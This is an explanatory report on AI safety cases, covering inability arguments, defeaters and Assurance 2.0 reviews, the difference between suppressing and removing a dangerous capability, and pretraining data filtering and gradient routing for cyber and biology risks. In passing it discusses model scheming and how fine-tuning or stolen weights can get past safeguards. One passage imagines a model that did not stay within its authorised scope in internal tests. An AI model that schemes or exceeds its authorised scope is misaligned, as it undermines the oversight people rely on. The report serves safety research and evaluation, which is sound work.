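# Reducing a dangerous AI capability and re-evaluating the model when a safety case is defeated

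## What are a safety case, an inability argument and a defeater?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated context. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have long written safety cases, and researchers, governments and some AI companies are now adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The simplest safety case for a model is that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. This argument fails if a test reveals the ability, or if a critic shows that the tests could never have found it. One possible response is for the developer to remove the dangerous ability from the model and test it again.

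*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to dissatisfaction with set design rules in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries used to show that a product was safe by following them. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. The reader of a safety case instead assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

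Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In their sketch for an imaginary model, the scope is limited by requiring a new case once the model has gained more than a year's worth of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, or once further training has used more than a tenth of the original computing budget. A safety case therefore applies to a particular version of a system and needs to be kept up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a document that runs from the start of development to decommissioning.

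Safety cases are widely used, but whether they work is not fully settled. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly believe they do, but that hard evidence is scarce. They also report that some critics think safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and about as hard to review.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Much later work on cyber risk builds on the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The template is an argument that a hypothetical model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, written in a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A small part of the argument shows how the notation works.

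Suppose a developer claims that its model is bad at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in. Nobody can observe this directly, so the developer substitutes a claim that someone can check: on a set of vulnerability-finding exercises, the model scored no higher than a person with one to three years of professional security experience. The evidence is the record of scores, perhaps with an independent review. The argument is the step from the scores back to the original claim, and it holds only if the exercises resemble real vulnerability hunting. In this notation, the author must state that condition as a "side-claim", so a sceptical reader has a specific claim to challenge.

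Goemans and colleagues call this kind of step "substitution". Their other common step is "decomposition", which breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and adds a side-claim that the narrower claims cover all of the broad one.

### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

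- **Inability:** the robber is an infant, as a system may be too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail, as a capable system may be unable to get past the restrictions around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal, as a capable system may reliably behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** the head of the security firm says the diamond is secure, as a credible AI adviser may vouch for another system.

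An inability argument is hard to prove. In the standard form that Clymer and colleagues give, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways someone could do harm with the model if it were freely available without restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any model with the dangerous capability could complete. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training) on worked examples of how to succeed. The developer must also argue that real attackers will not find strategies much better than those on the red team's list.

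An inability argument is implicit whenever someone uses a capability test to show that a system is safe, according to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the Goemans template. The institute, a British government body, helped to write the template. Confidence in the argument should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, according to the summary, because small errors in the tests or in the threshold then start to matter.

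Clymer and colleagues rate the scalability of inability arguments as weak, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends this concern to control arguments, which also need the system's abilities to stay under some ceiling. Removing one ability on purpose is appealing largely because, if it worked, a developer could keep using an inability argument for a single kind of harm while the model improved at everything else.

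### The top of the cyber template

The top-level claim of the cyber argument, C1.1, is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" as a qualitative judgement because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI. They split C1.1 into two claims. Claim C2.1 is that, even without safeguards, the system would not "uplift" attackers who use conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. Conventional cyberattacks use techniques that are well understood and already in use. Uplift here means raising an attacker to the effectiveness of the next tier up, for instance from an engineer with no security training to a junior security professional. Claim C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, which are AI-enabled and do not resemble any known attack.

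A third claim, C2.x, is that the two categories together cover every attack that matters. Goemans and colleagues treat this as true by logic, since an attack either is conventional or is not. That seems slightly hasty, because a test of whether the model lifts one attacker by one tier could miss a familiar technique that the model runs against thousands of targets at once. They come close to acknowledging this when they call for future work on attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent.

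The two main claims need different evidence because testers can know different things in advance about each. For conventional attacks, developers can use the record of past attacks to list "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically minded amateur who looks for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They don't have to test every risk model, because if the AI model can't help with the easiest ones, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. They derive proxy tasks from each risk model and run them, and most of the template consists of claims about the quality of that testing.

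With novel attacks the procedure fails at the first step, since nobody can write a risk model for a method that nobody has thought of, and without a risk model there is no proxy task. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that no release of a language model had so far led to a novel attack, and called the prospect speculative. They proposed to watch for such attacks after release, and they support C2.2 with three items of evidence:

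| Label | Evidence | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| E2.1 | Adequate monitoring | Watching the system, its downstream uses and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from specialist firms and government |
| E2.2 | A revision protocol | A written procedure for updating the safety case when the context changes |
| E2.3 | An emergency protocol | A procedure for taking the system offline promptly if the case is failing |

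These three all concern how soon the developer's organisation would notice trouble and what it would do next, and none of them measures the model. All three could hold even if the model were very good at inventing new attacks. So although C2.2 is part of an inability argument, its support looks much more like that of a control argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how many assumptions such a claim depends on once its details are filled in. In the paper's expanded version, whose details are all invented for illustration, monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, and the developer revises the safety case and takes the system offline within seven days of the attack. A side-claim adds that no time is lost between the stages. The argument then infers that a week of an AI-enabled novel attack would cost less than $1 billion,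 because no past novel attack has cost more than that in the week after its detection. This inference uses past attacks to predict the cost of novel ones, which by definition do not resemble past attacks.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt which, if correct, removes the support for a claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, which the vulnerability example can illustrate. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as when somebody demonstrates the model finding serious flaws in real software. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, as when a fault in the test harness has made the scores unreliable. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim without disputing the evidence, for example because the exercises have little in common with real vulnerability hunting.

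Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters to C2.2. The first, D2.1, is that a novel attack could cause harm faster than anyone monitoring can notice and respond. This problem is worse if the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public, because people will have copied them and the developer canntake the copies offline. The second, D2.2, is that developers have strong incentives against the most extreme responses, such as shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market. Both defeaters are mostly undercutting, because even if the monitoring exists and the emergency protocol is well drafted, it would not follow that the harm stops in time or that executives give up the revenue. Goemans and colleagues leave the remedies to whoever writes a full case.

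Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely these two defeaters are to be right using a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. Each instance played an expert of some kind and revised its estimate over several rounds. The panel's estimated probability that investigation would confirm the defeater was 71% for D2.1 and 67% for D2.2, each plus or minus 6 points. These figures deserve little weight. The margin is the spread over ten repeats with the same model, so it measures the panel's consistency, not its accuracy. The panel also put seven of the template's eight defeaters between 62% and 73%, which suggests that it could hardly distinguish between them. D2.1 has stronger support from a simpler argument in the same paper, that attackers sometimes exploit vulnerabilities for long periods without detection and work hard to stay hidden.

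Defeaters also arise in published safety cases. Google DeepMind has released an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both top human-level stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives examples of harm that required no stealth. One is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. This casts doubt on the premise that a model would need stealth to cause severe harm. The other main example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker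 because it falls short of the $1 billion in losses that the reviewers had set as a mark of severe harm. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

If investigation confirms a defeater, it is called a sustained defeater, and either the argument or the system has to change. If some doubt remains and the developer explicitly assesses and accepts it, it becomes a residual doubt. The damage a defeater does depends on what else supports the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a case that inherits DeepMind's argument and adds oversight and other safeguards. Many of the defeaters it lists would defeat a standalone inability argument, but they matter less in this case because control measures provide much of its support.

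### Removal, suppression and safeguards

Suppose a model can write working attack code for the software that runs power stations, and its developer wants to stop it from doing so.

The developer could place a classifier in front of the model to block such requests, train the model to refuse them, or restrict who has access. These safeguards leave the model as capable as before, and a thief who copied the weights could run it without the classifier.

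Or the developer could train the model further until it produces only useless code for power-station software. Ordinary tests would then find nothing. This is suppression if the ability is still in the weights and an odd prompt or a little fine-tuning brings it back. It is removal only if the ability has gone from the weights, so that an attacker would have to teach it from scratch. The two can look identical from outside, so "capability reduction" is the neutral term for when nobody yet knows which has happened. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, classes most of the common gradient-based methods as suppression and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

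Other authors define suppression and removal differently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) counts output filters as suppression and uses "removal" to mean taking out the influence of particular training data. Removal in this sense does not guarantee the loss of an ability. A model retrained from scratch without a given set of documents may still infer much of their content, because models generalise beyond the text they have seen.

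Only reduced ability can support an inability argument, because C2.1 has to hold "even absent safeguards". An assessor therefore disregards the classifier, the refusals and the access rules when judging what the model can do. If the model can still write the attack code, the claim is false, however good the classifier is. Safeguards can support a safety case, but it will be a control or trustworthiness argument, with its own burden of proof.

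Suppression is an awkward case because fine-tuning may restore the ability. Goemans and colleagues include fine-tuning among the usual enhancements in a realistic setting, so if an attacker could restore the ability that way, C2.1 fails just as it would have before the change. The developer may reply that outsiders cannot fine-tune the model because its weights are on guarded servers. That may be true, but the case then depends on the servers' security. Clymer and colleagues classify both unlearning and the filtering of training data as control, since they imagine a developer who keeps checking whether the system has relearned the dangerous facts and erases them again whenever it has.

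## When does changing the model answer a confirmed defeater?

Once an investigation has confirmed a defeater, the developer has to change the argument or the system. Changing the model is one option, and whether it helps depends on what the defeater is about. Barrett and colleagues propose changing the model for one defeater in their cyber example. They use Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its standard, indefeasibility, requires a case's writers to have dealt with every doubt they can find and to be confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion.

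### How Assurance 2.0 handles a doubt

A reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of an argument, and it takes effect before anyone investigates it. The affected claim and every claim above it become "unsupported". *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) allows the doubt to be vague, little more than a note that something seems to be missing. In the cyber template, such a note on the monitoring evidence would leave C1.1, the claim of no unacceptable cyber risk, unsupported.

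An investigator then examines the defeater and records the result as a small, separate argument. If the investigator refutes the defeater, the main argument stands unchanged. If the investigator sustains it, the developer has to fix the flaw unless it is minor enough to accept as a residual doubt. If the investigation is inconclusive, the claim remains unsupported, so the developer can't complete the safety case while the question is open.

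After a repair, the authors can mark the old defeater "addressed" and keep it as a comment for future reviewers. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a comment can be hard to follow, because it describes a problem in an argument that no longer exists. They suggest the alternative of rewriting the old investigation to show why the defeater fails against the new argument. This seems better for a changed model, because the developer must then show that the earlier problem does not occur in the new version.

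Assurance 2.0 also separates "exact" defeaters from "exploratory" ones. An exact defeater is the negation of a claim, so if an investigation sustains it, the claim is false. An exploratory defeater only casts doubt on the claim, so sustaining it leaves the claim unsupported. For example, claim C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. "The system does pose a risk of novel cyberattacks" is an exact defeater of C2.2. "Past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks" is exploratory, since it could be true even if the model were harmless.

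Even if C2.2 were false, C1.1 would only be unsupported. C2.2 is one of several premises for C1.1, and a conclusion can be true even when one of its premises is false. For example, the risk of novel attacks might be real but small enough to accept. Better evidence may be enough to fix an unsupported claim, but if the claim is false, the developer has to change the system or claim something else.

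### Attacks that nobody notices for weeks

Barrett and colleagues divide the seven days in their invented case into one day to detect a novel attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Defeater D1, which concerns the day for detection, is historical evidence that novel attacks made without AI have stayed undetected for many weeks. Barrett and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware as examples of exploitation that went undetected for a long time, and they think an investigation would quite likely sustain D1.

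D1 is easy to confuse with D2.1 from the original template, and Barrett and colleagues write at one point as if D1 came from that template. D2.1 compares the speed of the harm with the speed of the response, while D1 concerns only detection. For example, D1 would apply if intruders read email unnoticed for two months, even though the damage might build up slowly. A worm that wrecked thousands of machines in an hour would fall under D2.1, even if everybody noticed it the same afternoon.

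In a table entry for D1, Barrett and colleagues suggest modifying the system to reduce its ability to cause novel cyberattacks, then collecting and evaluating new evidence. They don't explain how to reduce the ability, or how to decide what new evidence to collect and how much reduction would be enough.

The change would also leave D1 as true as before. Changing a model cannot shorten the time for which past attacks went undetected, and can only lower the harm that depends on fast detection. As a rough calculation, suppose expected harm is the number of AI-enabled novel attacks, multiplied by the damage each does per day and by the days until the model goes offline. If detection takes thirty days instead of one, the time until the model goes offline rises from seven days to thirty-six, and expected harm rises about fivefold. To get back to the original figure with the same daily damage, the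 developer would have to make such attacks about 81% rarer.

Making attacks rarer would not repair the whole argument. The invented case also includes the claim that an attack would cost less than $1 billion in a week, and a thirty-six-day attack could cost much more, even if such attacks were rare. D1 would also still apply to the claim of detection within one day, so under the rules of Assurance 2.0 everything above that claim would remain unsupported. Reducing the model's ability deals with D1 only if the developer also rewrites the argument so that C2.2 depends mainly on what the model cannot do and no longer on detection within a day.

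The rewritten argument would need evidence that the model cannot produce novel attacks, and Goemans and colleagues thought such evidence might be impossible to get. A developer might get around this by reducing the ordinary skills that a novel attack would probably require, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and testing for those skills. This seems the most natural way to carry out the proposal, but someone would also have to defend the claim that novel attacks require those skills.

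Leaving the model alone and accepting D1 as a residual doubt has a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues consider a case where monitoring does catch novel attacks, but sometimes late. Someone must then estimate how likely late detection is and how much harm would follow, which they concede is hard to do convincingly for attacks of an unknown kind. They tentatively suggest putting more emphasis on resilience and arguing that it would be sufficient.

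### What the priority scores measure

A developer with several open defeaters has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose a score for this and try it on D1 and on a second defeater of their own, D2. D2 is evidence that staff have failed to follow a shutdown protocol because decision-makers were under pressure to keep the system online. With all weights set to 1, the formula is:

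$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{probability} + \text{impact}}{\text{effort}}$$

| | D1: late detection | D2: shutdown protocol not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an investigation sustains the defeater | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact: rise in confidence in the parent claim if an investigation refutes it | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort needed to investigate it | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Priority score | 1.38 | 0.85 |
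| Suggested change if an investigation sustains it | Reduce the system's ability to cause novel attacks, then collect new evidence | Give an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions |

On these figures, the developer should investigate D1 first. The inputs are hypothetical, so the scores don't describe any real system. Even with real inputs, they would only rank the investigations. They would not show how dangerous either flaw is, whether the suggested change would work, or how much time and money it would take. "Effort" covers only the work of finding out whether the defeater is right, so D1's score would be the same even if retraining the model took months.

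The formula also lets a defeater score highly without mattering, because it adds the chance that the defeater is right to the benefit of finding that it is wrong. A defeater with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.3 and no impact would score 3.0, more than twice as much as D1. Impact hardly affects the scores in the example either, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 without it. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact figures are much smaller than the probabilities, and they advise developers to check how far the choice of weights affects the result. The impact figures come from multiplying the confidence in each part of the argument, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since presented a new way of calculating confidence.

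Before calculating the score, which is the last step of the procedure, a developer should pick out any defeater that challenges the reasoning itself, and then any that would force wide changes to the system, because a large change can invalidate analysis already done. Barrett and colleagues go on to the scores because they judge neither of the two suggested changes significantly more challenging than the other. That judgment is doubtful, because an independent authority over shutdowns would leave the model's test results as they were, while a change to the model would call them into question. By their own rule, the developer should probably address D1 first, without calculating scores.

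The procedure also treats defeaters as independent, but D1 and D2 are not. If the model became much worse at producing novel attacks, a quick shutdown would matter less, so one change could weaken both defeaters. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that a modification made for D1 might leave D2 inapplicable.

### Which doubts a change to the model can answer

A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, while an undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true. This distinction, for which Barrett and colleagues cite the philosopher John Pollock's article *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987), helps to show where changing the model is useful.

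"The model is too capable" is a rebutting defeater. Suppose a red team gets a model to devise a new kind of attack that works. The inability claim is then false because of what the model can do, which the developer can try to change. If the red team repeats the exercise on the changed model, tries at least as hard and fails, its original success is evidence about a model that the developer no longer plans to deploy.

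The developer does need the second exercise. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate why with a test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether a system has passed a test. In their example, engineers thoroughly validated the oracle against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Without further information about what changed, Bloomfield and Rushby consider that validation worthless as evidence that the oracle is sound for the new version. Much the same applies to a model's old test scores after a developer has deliberately altered the model.

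The objection that the tests are unreliable is different because it concerns how much the developer knows, and the tests will be just as unreliable when the developer runs them on a new model. Authors classify this objection differently. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses three categories of defeater, as Barrett and colleagues do, and puts doubts about the reliability of evidence under "undermining". Bloomfield and Rushby use only two, and they count inadequate evidence as undercutting.

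A little mathematics makes this clearer. Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and one of the measures they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here *p* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q* is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is 1 when the evidence could appear only if the claim were true, and 0 when the evidence is equally likely either way. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot carry out a certain attack, and the evidence is that it fails the test. If an incapable model would fail 95% of the time, but the testers' prompts are so poor that a capable model would fail 90% of the time, the measure is about 0.03 and the failure barely supports the claim.

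If the developer now retrains the model and it fails the same test again, the measure for that result is still 0.03. The result may even do harm, because a low score right after an attempt to reduce a capability looks like success. Better prompts would help much more. If they cut a capable model's failure rate to 5%, the measure would rise to 0.9.

When tests are unreliable, changing the model can help indirectly by producing another kind of evidence. For example, a developer that left a subject out of the training data could cite its record of what it excluded as well as the test scores. The record would not be enough by itself, because models can infer things they never read, but it would not share the tests' faults.

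Changing the model cannot answer D1, because D1 is a doubt about whether the monitoring evidence establishes detection within one day. The proposal by Barrett and colleagues makes sense only as a way to make the safety case depend less on that evidence. Better evidence about detection would answer D1 more directly, if anyone could obtain it.

### The other responses

The easiest response is often to claim less. Barrett and colleagues contrast a claim that a system poses no cyber risk with a claim that the probability of harm above a given number of billions of dollars is no more than a stated percentage. The second is weaker but easier to support. To answer D1, the developer could promise detection within sixty days instead of one. The evidence might support that, but the seven-day limit would fail, and the comparison with what past attacks cost in their first week would no longer apply.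 Somebody would have to decide that two months of exposure was acceptable. Narrowing the claim works less well against a rebutting defeater, because what remains may not be worth claiming. For example, a claim that a model could invent attacks only on power stations would reassure few people.

The developer can also keep the claim and change the argument for it. In a separate discussion of how to weigh evidence, Barrett and colleagues imagine monitoring that combines automated analysis of dark web chat groups with threat reports shared by companies' security teams. The more often one source catches attacks that the other misses, the more the second source adds to the case. This responds to the part of the argument that D1 attacks, though a careful attacker may well evade both sources. If the defeater were instead that the tests are unreliable, the equivalent response would be to run new tests.

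Adding a safeguard changes the system without changing the model. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a runtime monitor, which detects a hazardous condition while the system is running and masks it. For a language model, this could be a classifier that blocks requests for attack code. It would act before anyone launched the attack, so the developer would not have to wait for a victim to notice. But the classifier would have to recognise attacks unlike any its designers had seen, and monitoring for novel attacks is hard for the same reason. Because the model would keep its ability, the safety case would become a control argument.

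Restricting access also leaves the ability in place but reduces the number of people who can use it. Goemans and colleagues expect a real safety case to specify whether the developer releases the model in stages or to everyone at once, and whether users reach it through the developer's servers or can download it. Access through servers matters particularly for D2.1, because the developer can still switch the model off. Restricting access does little to answer D1, because an attack by a vetted customer could go unnoticed for as long as any other, although a shorter list of customers might make the attacker easier to trace.

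If none of this is enough, the developer can withhold the model. According to Barrett and colleagues, a case has failed to establish its top-level claim if a significant doubt remains that nobody can eliminate or mitigate. Withholding can also deal with faults that no capability reduction would fix. For example, a developer might shelve a release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

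That fault lies in how the model uses its abilities. Taking away its skill at cyberattacks might have limited the damage when it overstepped, but would not have made it stay within its limits. Shelving the release protects the public from misuse without requiring new evidence about what the model can do, but it does not remove the risks of internal use or theft. The decision is only weak evidence against D2.2, the worry that developers will not shut down or withdraw a model when they should, because postponing a model that has no paying customers yet is much easier than withdrawing one that people already depend on.

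## How can a dangerous capability be kept out of a model during training?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and, through reinforcement learning, to complete tasks. The developer can first act to keep out a dangerous capability in pretraining, by choosing the training text so that the model never learns the subject.

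### Leaving out documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest public tests of this idea. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

Their filter first screened documents by keyword. The team used another language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subject, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms, some as ordinary as "bioinformatics". About 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. In the second step, a classifier (a small model that sorts text) estimated the probability that each remaining document was about the unwanted subject.

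The amount of text the filter removes depends heavily on the probability at which the developer discards a document. In the last phase of pretraining, which used 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text, the keyword screen alone removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0% at a threshold of 0.0105, which discards any document with more than about a 1% chance of being on the subject. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed 2.0%.

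O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing harmless documents rather than miss ones that would teach the model something the developer wanted to keep out. On a test set, their keyword screen caught 98% of the documents about the unwanted subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. These figures describe the keyword screen alone, on a test set with many biology papers, so they don't measure how often the whole filter errs on ordinary web pages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites them as a weakness of the classifier.

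The team compared four filtered models with an unfiltered one. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25% on either test of dangerous knowledge.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in last phase | Dangerous knowledge, multiple choice | Dangerous knowledge, answers rated separately | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
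| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

Both tests of dangerous knowledge use questions from WMDP-Bio, which experts wrote as a safe proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so for the first test, which is multiple-choice, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second test, the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. Filtering lowered scores on the second test to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, it removed only 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, so the filtered models either kept some knowledge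 or could still guess some answers without it.

Filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the keyword screen in both phases. The apparent gains in general knowledge come almost entirely from a test of predicting a passage's last word, so they are probably not a real benefit of filtering. Building and running the full filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The filtered models also resisted relearning better than models that the team had altered after training.

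Filtering did much less to stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A post-training method called circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract in the prompt, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

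This matters for an inability argument because a realistic setting may include a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model probably offers limited uplift, since a person could use the search tool directly. Their reply is fair for facts that are easy to look up, but less convincing when the hard part is combining information from many sources.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data. This did no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

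*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared six kinds of classifier. The best was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents caught). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

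On questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because they measure it against the 25% that guessing would score:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

In the experiment, filtering caused no significant drop in scores on tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model already scored close to chance on the test of the dangerous ability, so the experiment shows little about how well filtering would work on a model that would otherwise have a serious dangerous ability.

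Chen and colleagues also used the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier to check the documents that the smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. This may be because the team had scored the classifiers on documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages. A developer therefore cannot rely on a classifier's accuracy instead of testing the trained model.

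Several developers already filter their pretraining data, but they publish little about it. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies were "incredibly secretive" about the details.

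According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 filtered its training data to remove the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Fine-tuning on the missing genomes can improve some of the model's dual-use abilities, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so nobody can tell how much the filter reduced these abilities. To measure the reduction directly, a developer has to train an unfiltered version too, which roughly doubles the cost.

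### Leaving out single tokens

Dangerous information often appears in a few sentences of an otherwise harmless document, so a filter that removes whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the harmless text with them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for tests of real dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

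The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They picked out about 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that it covered phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling the whole training set this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on these labels and used it instead.

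They tested two ways of filtering the marked tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for what follows, but is not trained to predict it. The stricter method also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. Replacement makes some sentences incoherent but leaves the model less to learn from.

Replacement had the larger effect. With replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. The 7,000 figure warrants some caution. The ordinary models covered only about two orders of magnitude of computing power, so it seems to depend on extending their trend below the smallest model. It also does not measure the resources an attacker would need to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

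Question-answering tests support the general finding. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models did about as well on two medical exams as guessing would. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in more distant subjects.

Token replacement made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After the same refusal training, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. However, the models trained on filtered data were worse at telling one area of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily teach such a model to refuse questions on one part of a filtered subject and answer questions on the rest.

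Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, which can learn harmless subjects from what remains. However, removing more text makes a model of any given size perform worse overall. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

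### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Another approach is to train the model on text about the dangerous subject but control where in the network it stores what it learns. After each prediction in training, an algorithm calculates how changing each weight would have reduced the error. It then uses these results, called gradients, to adjust the weights. Normally, any text can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, in which the developer blocks some of the adjustments so that text on a chosen subject mainly changes a chosen part of the network. The developer later deletes that part.

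Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. In one experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved a small share of the weights for biology, namely those belonging to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then depended on the label of each article:

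| Text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved weights, which are set to zero | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The training in the second row prepares the model for the deletion, because the model has to learn to predict other text without the reserved weights. In the experiment, 10% of the non-biology text went into this group and the other 90% counted as unlabelled. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

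Any biology in the unlabelled group can adjust every weight, but Cloud and colleagues explain that this may do little harm because of an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved weights hold useful features for biology, they also help to predict unlabelled biology. That leaves fewer errors to correct, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

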